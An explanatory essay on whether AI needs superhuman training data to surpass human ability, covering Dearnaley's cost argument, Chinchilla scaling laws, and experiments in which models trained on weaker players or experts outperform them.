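# Does superhuman AI need superhuman training data?

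## What is the dispute about?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from things people have written, such as books, websites, scientific papers and computer code. The best models now match or beat expert scores on standardised tests in many professional and scientific subjects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Forecasters disagree about how much further models can improve. Some think a model can pass human level only if it learns from superhuman training data, meaning material that shows skill or knowledge beyond what the best humans have produced. Others think existing data would be enough, meaning everything people have already written, measured or recorded, whether or not anyone has fully understood it. They argue that a strong reasoner could use this data to make discoveries,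 test them, and learn from the results. The disagreement matters for forecasts because nobody has a store of superhuman data, so progress may slow somewhere near human level if models need one.

### A model that has read all of physics

Suppose a model has read every physics paper, textbook and data table up to today. Can it produce the next theory, and if so, what would it have to learn from?

Such a theory could fill an obvious gap, because physicists still lack a common framework for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles. They have developed candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment has shown which, if any, is correct, as a theoretical physicist points out in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026).

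Models are already very good at the calculations physicists do. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes how Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, gathered 50 solved but unpublished problems. Each would take someone at the top of the field about a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first seemed to get nearly 90% of them right. Raju's team then showed it the official solutions, and it found subtle errors in them. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, at a cost of less than $3 a problem.

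Those problems all had definite answers inside theories that physicists already use. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws (such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion) and new mathematical frameworks (such as calculus). It lists AI examples of new solutions and new laws, but its table has a question mark for frameworks. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page document setting out an approach to quantum gravity, written with heavy use of GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports reactions ranging from praise to "publicity stunt". A physicist took part throughout, so we can't learn much from the episode about what the model would have done alone.

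Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein test" of the question: train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (quoted in Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, set the cutoff much earlier. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science that people had before Newton, and they think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. The two thought experiments are compatible, because a system trained on knowledge up to 1911 would have calculus, electromagnetism and special relativity to build on, none of which was available before Newton.

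Einstein's theory also illustrates two uses of data. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian theory could explain. General relativity gave that figure without being adjusted to fit it. The theory also predicted that starlight passing the Sun should bend by twice the Newtonian amount. To check that, Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues needed new observations, which they made during the solar eclipse of 1919.

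### How a model learns

A model is, at bottom, a huge collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training means changing them, and developers do it in several ways.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts a very large body of text or other data piece by piece, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The right continuation is always what somebody wrote, so if a physicist made a mistake, the model scores best by predicting that mistake.

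In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make attempts like those that earned a higher reward more likely. People can supply the reward by rating answers, or a program can supply it automatically. For example, the model might write many solutions to a physics exercise with a known numerical answer, and a program would compare each final number with the right one. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, without anyone having to show the model a worked solution.

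A verifier is anything that checks whether an output is right, such as a proof checker, a software test suite, the rules of a game or a laboratory experiment. Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?* compares a proof checker to a spell-checker, which confirms that every word is spelled correctly but not that you wrote the essay you meant to write. Verifiers vary enormously in speed. A program can compare two numbers in an instant, while the eclipse observations that tested general relativity came four years after the theory.

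Self-generated data, also called synthetic data, is training material that an AI model has produced. Examples include paraphrased textbook chapters, practice problems and long worked solutions. Developers already use a good deal of it. The dispute is partly about how much new ability a model can gain from training on it.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another model, or on those of an earlier or slower version of itself. If a model solves a problem only after a long search through failed approaches, training its successor on the finished solution can let the successor reach that solution much more directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, improved in this way, as Genewein and colleagues describe. Its neural network guided a search through possible moves, the search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone,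 and the network then learned from the search.

### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments about superhuman data often slide between three claims, which call for different evidence.

The prior-data claim is that superhuman data must exist before anyone can train a superhuman model. People usually support it by pointing to how pretraining works. The essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement) describes language models as simulators of whatever produced their training text, which is mostly people. On this account, a much larger model would simulate an ordinary person much more accurately, but the simulated person would be no smarter. A model trained on physics papers would likewise write papers that today's physicists might write, and it would need better training data to produce the next theory.

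The reasoning claim is that human-level reasoning over existing data is enough. At least one episode in physics fits this claim well. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the "ether", the supposed medium of light, by looking for tiny differences in light's travel time. They found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shorten in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected differences. Einstein had the same result but offered special relativity instead, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts. Hassabis's test is in effect a test of the reasoning claim. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) doubts that current models would pass anything like it. He argues that they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing a new explanatory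 hypothesis where observations are scarce.

The outside-correction claim is that a system can make its own above-human data, but only if something outside it corrects its mistakes. A theoretical paper by Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, helps show why correction might matter. A discovery is, by definition, absent from the training data. The paper divides all possible statements into those the model has seen, a "frontier" of plausible candidates, and a vast remainder that is almost entirely false. Discoveries come from the frontier, but so do many convincing errors, because the training data make frontier statements plausible without settling whether they are true. If a share *g* of the model's frontier statements is true, it produces *g*/(1 − *g*) discoveries for every falsehood. If *g* is one tenth, for example,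 it produces one discovery for every nine errors, and a model trained on all ten statements would learn mostly mistakes.

The way to tell which ideas are right depends on the field. In mathematics, a proof is enough, and a computer can check it. In physics, several theories may fit all the existing data, and then someone has to take a new measurement to choose between them.

These claims are less mutually exclusive than the debate can suggest. The reasoning claim might hold for one problem and the outside-correction claim for another. The prior-data claim is harder to define because it depends on who must supply the data. If people must supply it, a model that became superhuman by training on its own checked output would refute the claim. A weaker version requires only that each round of training include examples better than the model's usual output. A system that produces such examples as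 it trains meets that condition, and this version hardly differs from the outside-correction claim.

### Which data, and what is missing from it

"Human data" covers at least three kinds of material. One is human opinion and explanation, such as textbooks, papers, forum answers and reviews. It contains what its authors understood, along with their errors. Most pretraining text is of this kind.

Recorded observations of nature differ from human opinion because they may contain patterns that the observer never noticed. Aya Abdelhaq, Pellegrino Piantadosi and Fernando Quevedo at NYU Abu Dhabi applied fairly simple AI techniques to experimental data on particles discovered in the 1950s and 1960s. According to WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026), the system identified organising principles behind dozens of particles without the mathematical tools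 that physicists of the time had used. This was a rediscovery of principles the researchers already knew. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, also learned from laboratory measurements, so its successes are evidence about learning from observations more than from opinion.

Another kind of training data is records of people performing a task. A finished spreadsheet shows what a banker concluded, while a screen recording shows the steps in order, including mistakes and corrections. The internet has far more finished work than records of how people produced it, and AI companies now pay for more of these records. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced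 AI.

The same essay concludes that data shortages would slow progress beyond human level but not stop it. It uses Herbie Bradley's distinction between shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A shortage of quantity means the developer needs more of the kinds of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles or coding exercises of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data teach the right skill but not well enough. Adding expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems would help, as would removing bad examples. Understanding AI reports that some physics students now earn $80 to $100 an hour writing training problems for data companies. A shortage of coverage means the dataset leaves out some knowledge or skills altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a particular factory.

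Forethought also uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that a developer could get from human experts and what they have built. A good undergraduate's demonstration lies below the ceiling, and a future superintelligence's would lie above it. The idea is vague, as Forethought concedes, but it distinguishes two situations that the phrase "running out of data" covers. A company short of undergraduate-level solutions can hire more people to write them, but hiring can't get it a demonstration better than the best human's. The lack of the next theory of physics is a third situation, a gap in coverage, and filling it may partly depend on a measurement that nobody has taken.

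### What "superhuman" can mean

The lowest bar for superhuman AI is to beat one expert at one task. Pocket calculators passed it long ago, and GPT-6 Astra passed it on those of Raju's problems that it got right and the specialist got wrong. The next bar is to beat every expert at every task. This is far more demanding because today's models are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* describes systems that excel on difficult tests but still fail at some basic tasks.

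Genewein and colleagues set a still higher bar, defining artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every area of human activity. They suggest comparing it with tens of thousands of specialists who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system would have to do better in a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 limit prevents the specialists from building a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. AlphaFold and AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

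What the prior-data claim rules out depends on how "superhuman" is defined. A single model that surpasses every expert would need abilities that no individual human has shown. An organisation might outperform other organisations without any such member. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that millions of copies of a human-level system, working quickly and sharing what they find, could together outperform any human institution. This is an open research question, and the answer probably depends on the kind of problem. But a limit on each copy's ability would not by itself limit what the group can do.

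## Why might superhuman AI need superhuman training data?

Roger Dearnaley makes the fullest case for the prior-data claim in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (November 2023). He thinks language models could become noticeably smarter than anyone who has ever lived, and that science and the economy would then advance very fast. But he argues that each further step up would require a vast new body of text written by the smarter systems, and that the cost of writing it would rise faster than the systems' ability.

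### Imitating people, and extrapolating from them

If language models simulate the people who wrote their training text, size alone won't make them smarter than those people. Dearnaley imagines a model large enough to simulate someone with an IQ of about 1,000. After pretraining on internet text, it would still write like the people on the internet, because none of that text was written by someone with an IQ of 1,000.

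Such a model would still gain some superhuman skill. People write encyclopedia articles and scientific papers slowly, often in groups and with many rounds of correction, and a large model could learn to produce text of that standard in a single pass. This would be useful and might speed up AI research for a while, but Dearnaley expects the gains to level off because these texts contain only what groups of people managed to work out.

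Developers could also try to make a model extrapolate beyond its training data. Only about one person in 30,000 has an IQ above 160, so the internet holds a little text from people at that level and almost none from above it. A model that has learned how writing changes between IQ 80 and IQ 160 might continue the trend. Dearnaley guesses, without experimental evidence, that this would probably work up to 180, maybe up to 200 and perhaps up to 220, and he allows 240 to be generous.

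He expects a limit because some effects of intelligence are much easier to extrapolate than others. It is easy to imagine a smarter writer who makes fewer mistakes and knows more words, but harder to predict how someone would solve a problem that nobody has solved, or what they could do by combining several abilities of that kind. Someone from a society of geniuses would also have had equally brilliant teachers and predecessors, and no existing text shows what that society would know.

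Dearnaley thinks the only reasonable way past that limit is for the systems at IQ 240 to write a new corpus at least as large as the internet, and for developers to pretrain the next model on it.

### The Chinchilla result

His estimate of how much text this would take relies on a finding in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which examined how a developer should spend a fixed amount of computation on pretraining. The developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. Doubling both therefore takes four times as much computation.

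Earlier research had recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger but give it only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and text should grow about equally. They then tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but its training text was 1.4 trillion tokens long, more than four times as long as Gopher's. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

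Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became a rule of thumb that has held up well under scrutiny. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but that the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever count was used. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) again found that parameters and training data should grow at nearly the same rate, though it recommends measuring text in bytes because tokens vary in length. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data are better.

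Developers now routinely exceed the ratio. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists 214 for Llama 3-70B and 484 per active parameter for Kimi K2, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a small model trained beyond the ratio costs more to train than it needs to but is cheap to run.

So the Chinchilla ratio describes the cheapest way to train a model when there is plenty of text. It is not a minimum that a model of a given size must have. The formula behind it makes this clearer:

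*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, and *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the experiments. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the training data grows. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will write next.

The formula partly supports Dearnaley. If the amount of text is fixed, the last term stays the same however large the model becomes, so a shortage of text does limit how much increasing the model's size can help. But the formula describes how well models predict text that people have written, and it has no term for the writer's intelligence. The experiments don't show, as Dearnaley concludes, that smarter systems need proportionally more text from smarter writers.

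### What each step would cost

Dearnaley assumes that a model able to simulate IQ 240 well needs at least 2.4 times as many parameters as one that simulates IQ 100. It also needs 2.4 times as much text under the Chinchilla rule. The systems that write this text are larger too, so each piece costs 2.4 times as much to produce. The total cost is therefore 2.4 × 2.4 = 5.76 times that of writing the original internet. In general, increasing capability by a factor of *k* multiplies the cost by *k*².

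The first internet was nearly free for AI developers, because people had already written it and developers only had to collect and filter it. The calculation therefore compares the new corpus with what the old one would have cost if AI systems had written it. Here is what happens when each generation is 2.4 times as capable as the one before, with the original internet as 1:

| Corpus | Notional IQ of its writers | Amount of text | Cost per piece | Total cost |
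|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original internet | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one step | 240 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.76 |
| After two steps | 576 | 5.76 | 5.76 | 33 |
| After three steps | 1,382 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 191 |

Capability has risen about 14-fold by the last row, while the cost of the corpus has risen 191-fold.

Dearnaley considers these figures optimistic. He suspects that the number of parameters would have to grow by a factor of 2.4², or 5.76. The amount of text and the cost per piece would then each grow by the same factor, and the first step alone would cost 33 times as much as the original internet. The figures also leave out the cost of experiments. Some of the simulated writers would be scientists, and somebody would have to do the laboratory work before their reports were worth training on.

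Dearnaley also doesn't think that a different kind of AI would escape the problem. In his view, a smarter system, however it is built, reaches its full potential only by learning from a culture of comparably smart predecessors. If the necessary knowledge grows as *k* to the power α, the cost of producing it grows as *k* to the power 1 + α. He is "pretty sure" that α lies between about 1 and 2, but he doesn't measure it. With α = 1, the third step costs 191 times as much as the original, as in the table. With α = 2, it costs about 2,600 times as much.

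Each new corpus takes more computing power to write than the last, but this slows progress only if the available computing power grows more slowly than the amount needed. If available computing power grows 2.4-fold per step and the first new corpus takes a year to write, the second takes 2.4 years and the third nearly six. If it grows tenfold per step, each corpus takes less time than the last. Dearnaley expects available computing power to grow faster than the amount needed at first, with the slowdown coming as hardware approaches physical limits. He acknowledges that he picked the slower growth rate because it gives an interesting result.

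### Can intelligence be multiplied?

The number 2.4 comes from dividing an IQ of 240 by an IQ of 100, but IQ scores can't be divided like lengths or weights, because they show how a person ranks among other people. An IQ of 130 means that someone scored higher than about 98% of the population, not that they are 1.3 times as intelligent as the average person. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, adds that going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. The scale loses its meaning at 240, because fewer than one person in a hundred billion billion would score that high, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

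*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that it makes sense to speak of intelligence growing exponentially only if a single scale ranks minds from less to more intelligent. Today's models don't fit neatly on such a scale because their abilities are uneven.

Dearnaley anticipates part of this objection. He doubts that an IQ of 1,000 means much, so he also defines it as ten times the computation that a model needs to simulate a person with an IQ of 100. This makes the arithmetic valid, because amounts of computation can be multiplied. But then the table shows only what it would take to train systems that use more computation, and nobody knows how much better at physics a system would be with 2.4 times as much. If it would be much better, a single expensive corpus might take AI far beyond human level, but if it would be only slightly better, progress could be even harder than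 Dearnaley fears.

### Must more ability come from more text?

In a comment on the essay, ChristianKl objected that Dearnaley treats a smarter version of the internet as the only thing that could improve a model. Developers can also write training data for particular skills. People with face-blindness struggle to recognise faces but are no less intelligent in general, which suggests that some abilities are fairly separate from overall intelligence. Training on data made for a particular skill, for example reasoning about probabilities, might likewise make a model much better at it than people are.

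Dearnaley accepted that a small dataset can add a narrow skill or bring out one the model already had. But he replied that making a model much smarter in general seems to take a dataset comparable in size to the pretraining dataset. He called this a widespread observation, not a proven fact. He also conceded that his argument fails if limited general intelligence, together with a growing set of narrow superhuman skills, is enough for runaway progress.

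Developments since 2023 strengthen ChristianKl's objection. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well the company's models predict its own computer code immediately after pretraining. According to the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length before they answer. The models therefore became much more capable without a matching improvement in text prediction, the skill that Chinchilla measures. This makes a fixed ratio between capability and pretraining text hard to defend, though it doesn't refute Dearnaley, because a pretrained model may have only so much ability for later training to bring out.

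Another commenter suggested that human-level AI could build tools that are superhuman at one job and use them to produce training data. For example, a superhuman proof-writing program could fill in all the missing steps in a mathematics textbook that is too hard for a model to follow. The model could then learn from the expanded version, without needing a generally superhuman author. This weakens the cost calculation in particular, because a narrow tool may be far cheaper to run than a system that is 2.4 times as capable at everything. Dearnaley agreed that narrow superintelligence is a much easier problem.

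Another reply is that a model may not be limited to what the writers of its training data knew. The results in an experimental physics paper depend on how nature behaves as well as on what the physicists expected, so a model might need to understand physics better than the physicists did to predict those results very accurately. The commenter who raised this also cautioned that a model trained to continue human text may go on writing like a person even if it has learned something that no person knows. Developers would then need a way to bring that knowledge out.

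The amount of text is a crude measure of what a model can learn from it. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in how repetitive, varied or relevant they are. A model might learn more per page from a corpus by very intelligent authors, and so need less text. Dearnaley expects it to need more, because more complex behaviour should take more examples to learn. Nobody can settle this by experiment until such a corpus exists.

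### Could models learn more from less?

Dearnaley also assumes that future models will need about as much text for their size as models did in 2022, with no gain in sample efficiency (how much a learner gets out of a given amount of data). But a child learns to talk and reason from far fewer words than a language model reads, so greater efficiency is possible.

Dearnaley has several answers to this. People learn from their senses as well as from language, and the senses may supply a hundred times more information. Their brains have also evolved many specialised parts, whereas a language model has a fairly uniform design. And however well a model can reason, it doesn't use that reasoning to decide what to learn from each page during pretraining, because a simple algorithm adjusts its weights in the same way regardless of its ability.

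These points explain why today's models need so much text, but they give less reason to think that all future models will. One commenter imagined AI systems as smart, immortal people who think 10,000 times faster than we do and share everything they learn. Such systems might do many years' worth of AI research in a few months and find designs that learn much more efficiently. Dearnaley replied that AI systems can't keep getting faster or more numerous forever, because signals can't travel faster than light and resources run out. That is true, but the systems would only need to find a better design before reaching those limits.

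Human researchers have already made some progress in training better models on a limited amount of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by only 3%. They asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, the models eventually began to memorise the text, and their predictions of new text got worse. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved the results further. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. In another test, on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens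 than the standard one did with 73 billion.

A 5.17-fold reduction in text would more than offset the extra text in Dearnaley's first step, and would offset nearly all of it in the second. But the method needs more computation, so it would not reduce the total cost by the same factor. And 200 million tokens is only one seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's training data, although Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that the reduction would persist at larger scales.

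AI systems have also begun to contribute to the kind of research the commenter had in mind. OpenAI reports a steep improvement in pretraining during 2026, which it attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI thinks a rapid series of further advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. It doesn't disclose how much text each model was trained on, so it's unclear how much of the improvement, if any, comes from greater sample efficiency.

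### Feedback in place of a bigger library

Dearnaley later added a postscript that considerably narrows the argument. In mathematics, simulated physical environments and perhaps programming, a computer can check answers quickly and easily. Dearnaley accepts that AI systems in these fields may be able to generate their own high-quality training data and reach far superhuman levels. He doubts that the same method would work in enough of science and engineering to produce runaway progress, because it takes much longer to find out whether a scientific result is correct and valuable. He therefore thinks we might have AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 long before we have AI scientists of similar ability. Progress so far has roughly followed this order, with OpenAI naming mathematics and cybersecurity as fields where its recent models have shown transformative abilities.

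A related argument also starts from the dependence of today's models on human data. Its supporters say that an AI might reach human level by learning everything people can teach it, but that superintelligence means learning things nobody knows. They argue that this requires exploration, which means trying strategies that go beyond the training data, and ground-truth feedback, which means finding out from the results whether those strategies work, even when no human could judge them.

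This is a version of the outside-correction claim, and it doesn't require anyone to write a superhuman corpus in advance. A Go program can try a move that no human master would choose and learn from whether it wins the game. The program produces the superhuman examples during training, and the time and effort this takes depend on how many attempts it needs and how hard each one is to check. Checking takes almost no time in Go, but testing a new theory of gravity could take years.

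Supporters of this argument cite AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold as systems that have already become superhuman in this way. The two game-playing programs fit the description well, but AlphaFold is a weaker example because it learned from existing laboratory measurements and did no experiments of its own.

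## Can a model trained only on human work outdo the people it learned from?

Experiments since 2024 show that a model trained only to predict what people wrote or did next can do better than the best person in its training data. It can do this without outside correction, such as the wins and losses a Go program learns from. The main reasons are fairly well understood.

### Chess learned from weak players

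In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the first controlled demonstration that a model can outdo the people it learned from. They built three training sets from games people had played on Lichess, a free chess server, with players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a small language model on each set to predict the written record of a game, character by character. The models never received the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths, and lost any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move within five tries.

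The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

The two models outdid the people they learned from only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move about as often as it predicts the players would. Close to 0, it picks the most probable move almost every time.

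Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can't beat its best teacher by copying faithfully, at least if all the teachers face the same positions equally often. A perfect copy performs like the average of its teachers, which can't be better than the best of them. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor its most likely move, without changing what it has learned. Suppose 60% of players find the good move in some position, and the other 40% make several different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move 60% of the time. Near 0, it plays the good move almost every time, even if no single player is that reliable.

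### A vote that cancels mistakes

In effect, the players are voting on each move. To see how much a vote can help, take a yes-or-no question and three experts who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right if all three experts are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three experts are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such experts, it would be right about 98% of the time. But if the experts all make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than any one of them. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each of the three is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

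Voting works well with weak chess players because they often play sensibly until they blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same way. The gains in the experiment are consistent with this. By Stockfish's estimates, choosing the most probable move raised the 1000-cap model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500-cap model failed because its teachers' moves weren't varied enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that came up often, the players' choices were less varied in the 1500 set than in the other two. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because most middlegame positions occur only once and can't be compared this way.

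### Experts who know different things

Voting works badly on subjects where most people share a misconception. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls the voting effect "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can beat its sources. In "skill selection", the model follows whichever people know the subject. In "skill generalization", it combines pieces of knowledge that no single person had in full.

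The researchers tested all three with a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people, places and other things. They gave everything in it a fictional name so that a model couldn't already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with a partly wrong version of the graph, wrote paragraphs about it. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs, then asked the models to complete statements of fact.

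In the voting test, each expert had only 20% of the facts right, and the errors were random. A model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% of the facts right at a temperature of 0. This is possible because about 20 experts give the right answer for any given fact, while the wrong answers are spread over so many names that far fewer experts agree on any one of them. At a temperature of 1, the model was hardly better than a single expert.

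For skill selection, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the graph, concentrated in particular subjects. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy. The experts did have to write more about what they knew than about what they didn't. Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for two experts, *a* and *b*:

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b) × (*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0

Here *r* is how well each expert answers a question, *g* is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote, and E is the average over all questions. In other words, the expert who answers a question better should usually write more about it.

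Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Averaged over both subjects, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that faithfully copies the mixture is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. If each writes half the text on both subjects, the model is right 60% of the time, the same as either expert.

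Skill generalization was harder. Each question required combining two facts that different experts knew. For example, one expert might know which country a person comes from, and another might know that country's capital. The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised accuracy to more than 60%.

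Each effect therefore needs a different kind of variety in the data. Voting needs people whose errors are independent, and selection needs specialists in different subjects. Generalization needs many examples that combine facts. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples from within each expert's own subject, up to the 80,000 they had.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

A more ambitious argument, from Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97". To predict the factors after reading "8,633", a model must work backwards, which is much harder. Nobody knows a practical way to do this for very large numbers on an ordinary computer.

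Yudkowsky also gives the example of a scientific paper's results section. The scientist only had to record what happened, but a model has to predict it, so it has to model the experiment as well as the author. People post games between chess engines, which play far better than any human, and predicting those moves well takes more chess skill than anyone who posted them has.

In the late 1500s, Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night without discovering the laws that govern its motion. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a model that would have to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Training would reward any improvement in the model's grasp of planetary motion, even after it understood that motion better than Brahe did.

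This is a strong reply to the idea that training on human text doesn't reward a model for being smarter than the people who wrote it. But a model may not learn everything that training rewards. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a critic objected that the abilities a perfect predictor would need reveal little about what a real system, with limited size and a particular design, will learn. Defenders answered that the essay only needs to show that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers.

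A model that predicts text well may still be unable to use what it has learned. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* found that fairly small language models were consistently better than people at guessing how a text continues. At the time, models were generally thought to be worse than people at answering questions and writing code, so being better at the training task didn't make them better at everything else.

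### Accurate orbits, wrong gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the Brahe example. They simulated planets orbiting many suns and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The model predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

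The researchers then trained the model further on a small set of examples showing the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that had already learned something like Newton's laws should have needed few examples to get the rest right. But its predicted forces were poor, and the law of gravity that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems the researchers looked at. The model seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but little else.

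*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The model started training with no information about which bins were close together in space, and it never learned this well enough to calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave their models continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples so that small errors wouldn't build up.

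With these two changes, a model given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse to it, as Johannes Kepler had done. The researchers then gave the model only the most recent positions, which made it harder to rely on the shape of the whole orbit, and the model learned to represent the gravitational force instead, as Newton's theory does.

A model can learn more than the shape of the orbits from records of planetary positions alone, but good predictions don't guarantee that it has. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they were looking for. They limited the model's input to recent positions because Newtonian motion depends only on the immediate past, and someone studying an unknown law might not know which restriction to try.

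For large language models, OpenAI reports a looser connection between prediction and ability. Its measure of average prediction error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. We can't credit the mathematical results to imitation alone, because later training and step-by-step reasoning also contribute to the models' abilities.

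### Predicting real experiments

Yudkowsky's results-section example can be tested directly. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 abstracts from recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each, changing the results but keeping the abstract coherent. Language models and 171 neuroscientists had to pick the real one. The researchers measured how predictable each version was to a model and counted the more predictable one as its choice, rather than asking it questions.

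On average, the models were right 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from the neuroscientists with the most expertise on the topic raised the human score to just 66.2%. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods as well. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the papers.

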